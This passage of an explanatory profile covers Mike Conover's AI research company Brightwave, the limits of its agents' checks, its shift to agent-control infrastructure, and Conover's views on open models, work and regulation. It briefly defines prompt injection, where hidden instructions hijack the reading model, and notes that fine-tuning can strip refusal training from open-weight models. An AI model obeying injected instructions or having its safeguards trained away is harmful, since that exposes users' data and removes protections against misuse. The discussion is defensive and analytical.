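Brightwave's documentation, *Agents & Outputs*, covers a later version of the product that also makes spreadsheets and slide decks. Several agents can work in parallel, so a user can ask for a report and a comparison table in one message. The report agent can also start other agents to draw its charts. Each claim in a report has a citation that opens the source passage. For a job like the 800 contracts, the software fills in a grid with a row for each document, a column for each question, and a cited finding in every cell.

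Much of this follows Conover's talk. He had objected to giving parts of a system human job titles such as "portfolio manager", because that makes the design harder to change, and Brightwave mostly names its agents after what they produce. The grid breaks a large question into many narrow ones. The agents follow the talk less closely on speed. Conover said when he announced them that "lightweight, asynchronous feedback" on finished work always beat close management. The analyst can do something else while the agents work in the background, but the finished report does not arrive any sooner, so this only partly avoids the latency trap.

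Brightwave compared the judge's criteria to unit tests, the small programs engineers use to check their code. The comparison overstates the judge's reliability, because a unit test runs the code and gives the same verdict each time on the same result, while the judge is a language model and can be wrong. The company also said the judge decides whether a report meets the user's requirements, but a report can meet them and still contain a false number. The fact-checking tools are meant to catch such errors, but the announcement did not explain how they work.

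Citations help an analyst catch false claims, because the analyst can open the cited passage and check whether it supports the sentence. They help less with omissions. If the agent overlooked a lawsuit on page 4,000, the report has no citation for it to open. Human approval is also a weaker check than it may sound, because some finished work waits for the user to accept or reject it, but the software deals with it automatically if the user does nothing.

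### Has anyone tested its accuracy?

It is unclear whether anyone outside Brightwave has tested its product. The company's launch announcement and documentation cite no independent test and give no error rate from its own testing.

The public evidence consists of praise, claims of time saved and an award, none of which measures how often Brightwave's reports are right. An unnamed investment chief at a family office, a firm that manages a wealthy family's money, said the product had cut the time needed to analyse filings and calls for more than 200 companies. Conover said in his talk that customers had become faster "by orders of magnitude", but gave no benchmark. Alessio Fanelli, a partner at Brightwave's lead investor, Decibel, called Brightwave one of the best products he had used. According to Brightwave, *Time* gave it a special mention in its list of the best inventions of 2024.

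A useful test would have experts list the important facts in a data room, then count the false claims in the software's report and the listed facts it missed. The test would need repeating with different models, since Brightwave lets users choose among closed models from several companies and the choice could affect the result.

### The change of chief executive

On 12 August 2025, SiliconANGLE's *Brightwave’s new platform orchestrates autonomous agents to create extensive research reports* named Conover as chief executive and Kotara as chief technology officer. Brightwave's company page gave them the same titles on 24 June 2026. Kotara was chief executive by 28 August, when the conference organiser AI Engineer last checked its company profile, *Brightwave*. AI Engineer's biography of Conover also describes his time as chief executive in the past tense. An older biography from Silicon Flatirons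 still calls him chief executive.

If Brightwave kept its page up to date, the change happened in the nine weeks between those two dates in 2026. Companies are often slow to edit such pages, so it could have happened earlier.

The company changed direction at around the same time. AI Engineer describes a shift towards infrastructure for AI agents, meaning software that controls which business systems, tools and data an agent can reach. The software would apply a company's rules to each agent, record what the agent did and supply login details when needed. One part already built controls what an agent running on remote servers may do on a user's own computer, where the agent needs a person's explicit permission. The software enforces these limits outside the model, so they do not depend on the model's judgement. In September 2026 the footer of Brightwave's website described the business as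 a "compliance-ready foundation" for connecting agents to the systems where people work. Brightwave still offered its research agents to private equity firms examining possible purchases.

Some of this work had begun earlier in 2026, when the company's engineers wrote about isolated computing environments for agents and about defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document to hijack the model that reads it. An agent that reads strangers' documents and also holds passwords needs these protections, so the new business grew at least partly out of problems the research product had raised.

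AI Engineer gives no date or reason for the change of chief executive, and there is no evidence that the new strategy caused it. It is unclear whether Conover left Brightwave or took another role there, and what he is working on now.

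## What has Conover said about open models, AI safety and human work?

In 2023 Conover and his colleagues at Databricks publicly argued for open models. By the autumn of 2024 he was running Brightwave and advising customers to use whichever model suited the job. He has said more about how AI will change work than about its dangers, and only a little about regulation.

Conover's interviews are the best evidence of his own views, although he gave them as a company representative. The Dolly announcements had nine or more authors and promoted a product, and Brightwave's marketing gives the company's position.

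### The 2023 case for open models

In the first Dolly announcement, Conover and colleagues gave reasons for a company to build its own model instead of sending data to the owner of a closed one. The problems that could benefit most from AI often involve a company's most sensitive information, which it may not want to share. Companies also differ in how much quality they need, what they can pay and how they want a model to behave.

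Reynold Xin, a Databricks co-founder, expanded on the second point in Unusual Ventures' *How open source AI will find product-market fit* (2023), saying it was very hard to build a chatbot that could talk about anything but not that hard to build a model for one field. A company that only wants to sort support tickets may do well with a small, cheap model. Conover and his co-authors went further, writing that most users of machine learning "are best served long term by directly owning their models".

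When it announced Dolly 2.0, Databricks said bias, accountability and AI safety were matters for "a broad community of diverse stakeholders rather than just a few large companies", according to KMWorld's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, a powerful and open large language model*. The Japanese translation on Qiita includes the same passage. The passage states the company's beliefs, not necessarily Conover's.

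He seems to have made a similar argument himself on the Latent Space podcast that April. According to Bitlauncher's summary, the argument was that outsiders with a background in ethics or security can find problems that a company's own team would miss. The summary garbles several names and often doesn't show who was speaking, so it is more reliable for the topics discussed than for Conover's words.

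At least one outside firm examined the model. Robust Intelligence's *Dolly 2.0 Generative AI Risk Assessment* gave the AI community a report on the model's risks. The firm sold AI testing, so the report also advertised its services. Outsiders can test a closed model by sending it requests, but with open weights they can also look inside the model and retrain it without the owner's permission.

Databricks had a commercial interest in open models. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told VentureBeat that close to 1,000 customers had already used a large language model on its platform. "Of course, we hope people will train their models on Databricks," he said in SiliconANGLE's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, an open-source AI like ChatGPT for commercial use* (2023), adding that people could use the models and data elsewhere. After leaving Databricks, Conover acknowledged in Latent Space's *How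 AI is eating Finance* (2024) that the company gained from more people having Dolly's dataset, whereas most companies would keep such a dataset to themselves as a competitive advantage. This interest doesn't make the arguments wrong, but it may be why the Dolly 2.0 announcement has only two sentences on safety and much more on what customers could do with the model.

### The main objection

A developer who releases a model's weights can't take them back. The owner of a closed model can block a user, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open model can't do this for copies on other people's computers. Safeguards are also easier to remove from an open model. Many models refuse harmful requests because their developers trained them to, and further training can undo that. Dolly showed how cheaply fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, which is as useful to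 someone who wants to remove refusals as to a company that wants a better assistant.

David Evan Harris, who had managed teams that kept harmful content off Facebook, raised a related worry in IRL's *With AIs Wide Open*. He feared that people would use language models to produce more disinformation and hate speech than before, and was concerned that Meta was releasing its Llama models with few restrictions. He did not oppose openness in general, and said he had a long history with open-source software.

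Conover had studied this kind of abuse with Truthy, where one warning sign was unconnected accounts posting the same text. That sign would be less useful against a campaign that used a language model, which can word every post differently.

Supporters of open release usually reply that it lets more people study a model's flaws and that it is dangerous for a few companies to control the technology. They can also point out that people misuse closed models. Open release helps more with finding flaws than with fixing them, because the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, led a large report on the risks and benefits of sharing models, which she discussed with Filan (2023).

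The objection matters more for more capable models. Dolly was weak even by the standards of 2023, so a malicious user gained little from it. It also had few safeguards to remove. Tech Brew contrasted OpenAI's guardrails with the warning in Dolly's documentation that the model might produce "objectionable content". By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese and only months behind the leading closed ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The case for releasing Dolly does not necessarily apply to models this capable.

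Conover did not address the objection in either Dolly announcement, and it does not come up in his 2024 interviews. His reported point about outside experts covers how people might discover a flaw, but not what to do about copies already in use.

### Choosing closed models

Conover did not pick a side when Clint Betts asked him in autumn 2024 whether open or closed AI would win. In *Mike Conover Transcript*, he said of Meta's decision to release Llama, "I do not think it is pure generosity of spirit". He attributed it to "commoditizing your complement", a strategy in which a company tries to make the things people use alongside its product cheap and plentiful. Meta's news feed and chat services depend on language, so they improve as language models do, and outside developers who build on Llama contribute to that improvement.

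Dolly could fit the same strategy, though Conover did not say so. A free model with free training data gave companies a reason to use Databricks' platform.

He then gave a practical reason to use closed models. Meta's largest model had about 400 billion parameters and took a fair amount of engineering to run. The best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were roughly comparable, so it was convenient to leave that work to someone else. His advice was to "choose the right tool for the job", which he said was also Brightwave's approach.

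A few months earlier, he had told Latent Space that companies had less and less reason to train their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on. He estimated that a fairly ordinary one cost $5 million to $40 million. He said the benefit was shrinking because developers were training on much the same data and getting models that behaved alike. He expected fewer companies to try, and thought this probably had "some material negatives", but didn't name them.

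Conover was more hopeful about fine-tuning data, because a good set of examples could give an existing model a behaviour that competitors' models lacked. Databricks had tried to show something similar with Dolly. Brightwave also trained smaller models of its own, including some that checked whether a source supported a claim.

Brightwave later let users choose between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, all closed models, for the main research work. It also advertised a partnership with Anthropic, so by then it had a commercial interest in closed models. Its engineers built software that sends requests to different providers and switches when one fails. This makes Brightwave less dependent on any single supplier, which is one of the benefits of owning a model. But it does not provide the privacy that Databricks had emphasised, because text from clients'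 confidential documents presumably still goes to a model that another company controls.

Conover's statements in 2023 and 2024 differ mostly because he was answering different questions, rather than because he had changed his mind. In 2023 he and his colleagues were arguing that good open models should exist and that companies would benefit from owning one. In 2024 he was explaining which model a small company should use in its product. He could want open models to exist and still pay for a closed one. He also seems to have seen a place for both from the start. A listener's notes on the April 2023 podcast, in The Philosophical Cafe (2023), list "why there is also a need for closed-source products" among the topics. Xin likewise said that Databricks could use proprietary models while supporting open ones.

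The claim about ownership is harder to reconcile with Conover's later work at Brightwave. The company handles very sensitive documents, so it is the kind of company the first Dolly announcement described, yet it relied on closed models for its main product. Either Conover came to think that convenience and quality mattered more than ownership, or the sentence about "most" users was always more Databricks' view than his. He has not explained which. He also has not withdrawn his argument that safety needs a broad community, and advice about choosing the right tool for a job does not affect that argument.

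### Accountants and the spreadsheet

Conover usually compares AI's effect on work to that of VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, released in 1979. He told Betts that an accountant in 1978 would have described the job as running the numbers by hand on a paper grid, which nobody wants to do now. Companies still have finance departments, but the analysis has become much more sophisticated, and he expected language models to do the same for work that involves reading and writing. He apparently used the comparison as early as April 2023, in a discussion that, according to Bitlauncher, also covered how professionals first resisted spreadsheets and then embraced them.

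As an example from his own work, he said that sorting a conference's attendee list by each person's investment strategy used to take someone about three hours, and software could now do it in minutes. He thought people often fail to notice how tedious such tasks are because they have never known anything else. With less of this work, he said, they would have more time for colleagues, clients and family, and business deals would still depend on relationships.

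Conover expected people to keep making the decisions. When Betts asked what would happen if every investor used Brightwave, he said that language models "are not a replacement for human judgment". He added that some information will never be digital and that teams with different theories about the market will ask different questions. He gave Latent Space the example of asking the software how to profit from the growth of AI. It might suggest energy companies, since data centres need power, and then firms that store energy, since the supply from renewables fluctuates. He thought this kind of idea generation could "absolutely" be automated, but a person would then judge whether the idea made sense for the fund and fitted what its managers had heard from the companies.

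He was less certain how long that division would last. He called humans the ultimate "synthesizers and deciders" and immediately added, "maybe I'm wrong". Brightwave expresses more confidence in its marketing, which includes a blog post titled *A Partner in Thought: Why AI Will Make Financial Professionals More Valuable Than Ever*.

One weakness of the comparison with VisiCalc is that a research agent may replace more of the job. A spreadsheet calculates what an accountant sets it up to calculate, but a research agent can decide what to look up next and write the conclusion. A profession's history is also a poor guide to what happened to the people who were doing its routine work when the new tool arrived, or to those who would have started out doing it.

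Evidence from 2026 only partly supports the comparison. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread displacement, which fits Conover's view that whole professions will survive. It also found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, which fits his view less well. This gap does not prove that AI was the cause or show what happened in finance.

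Young workers do most of the tedious work that Conover wants to remove. In an interview with NYSE TV, quoted by Brightwave, he described young investment professionals working "hundred-hour weeks" on meticulous reading. Software that does this reading could give them better jobs or lead firms to hire fewer of them.

AI could also affect how analysts learn. Conover made a related point when he explained to Latent Space why Brightwave did not produce Excel spreadsheets. He said analysts work out what they think about a company by building its financial model, just as homework is meant to make a student think. He compared this to the difference between writing an essay and having one. Analysts could also work out their views by reading filings, a task Brightwave was built to speed up.

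In June 2024 Conover called producing spreadsheets "an explicit non-goal" for Brightwave, partly because a user can spend hours with one and miss a subtle error. By January 2026 the company's agents were making them, and it later advertised going from a data room to a "polished model in minutes, not hours". This does not contradict Conover, who had tied his objection to the technology of 2024 and left open whether people would continue to build spreadsheet models. But it does show how quickly the division of work between software and analysts can change.

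### Forecasts, regulation and larger risks

In autumn 2024, Conover expected that within six to twelve months models would do more work in the background, using tools such as databases and calculators, instead of answering one question at a time. Brightwave announced agents of this kind in August 2025. Conover would not say what AI would be able to do in five years. When Latent Space asked about 2034, he said that anyone who could convince you what the world would look like then was not necessarily to be trusted.

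Yet when Betts suggested that in five years "we may all just be unemployed and serving the robots", Conover disagreed, citing the attendee list and the accountants. Both examples involve tools that take over part of a job, so they offer little guidance about a system that could do all of it. Conover had declined to forecast that case, telling Latent Space that an AI which "truly does everything" was really hard to reason about.

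Conover's fullest comments on government are in a *#StartupsEverywhere* interview with Engine, which represents start-ups to policymakers. Engine asked about Colorado, which in 2024 had passed the first sweeping state law on AI. Conover praised the governor for working with businesses to refine the legislation, but did not say whether he supported the law. He thought the tools governments had used for the technologies of the past 30 years were wrong for AI, and wanted "rational, technically-informed" rules that would support innovation and national security. He did not say which tools he meant or what should replace them.

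Conover said the roughly $50 billion that the United States had allocated through the CHIPS Act, a law to support domestic chip production, was "nowhere near" enough. He wanted an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and said the country was funding chip production like California's high-speed rail. He cited jobs, workers' economic standing and the economy's dependence on chips. He did not discuss whether more computing power would make AI more dangerous.

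When Conover does talk about AI's risks, he usually means errors and bias. The first Dolly announcement ends with a warning about factual mistakes, bias and offensive or toxic answers, and a request that developers use good judgement. He told Latent Space that the worst failure was for a system to be "wrong in a convincing way". He also thought models absorb the political polarization and gender stereotypes in the text they learn from, a concern that connects his later work with his research on Twitter.

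Conover does not appear to have said publicly whether AI could cause human extinction or whether some models would be too dangerous to release. Neither subject comes up in his two long interviews from 2024 or in the one with Engine, and none of the chapters listed for Unsupervised Learning's *Co-Creator of Databricks Dolly Mike Conover on Open-Source LLMs* is about safety or regulation. The closest he came was telling Latent Space that training on human-level examples might not produce superhuman reasoning, because models largely imitate their training data. That is a reason to doubt one route to superhuman AI, but it does not apply to reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for results that no person has demonstrated. Conover later expected the best research agents to use reinforcement learning.
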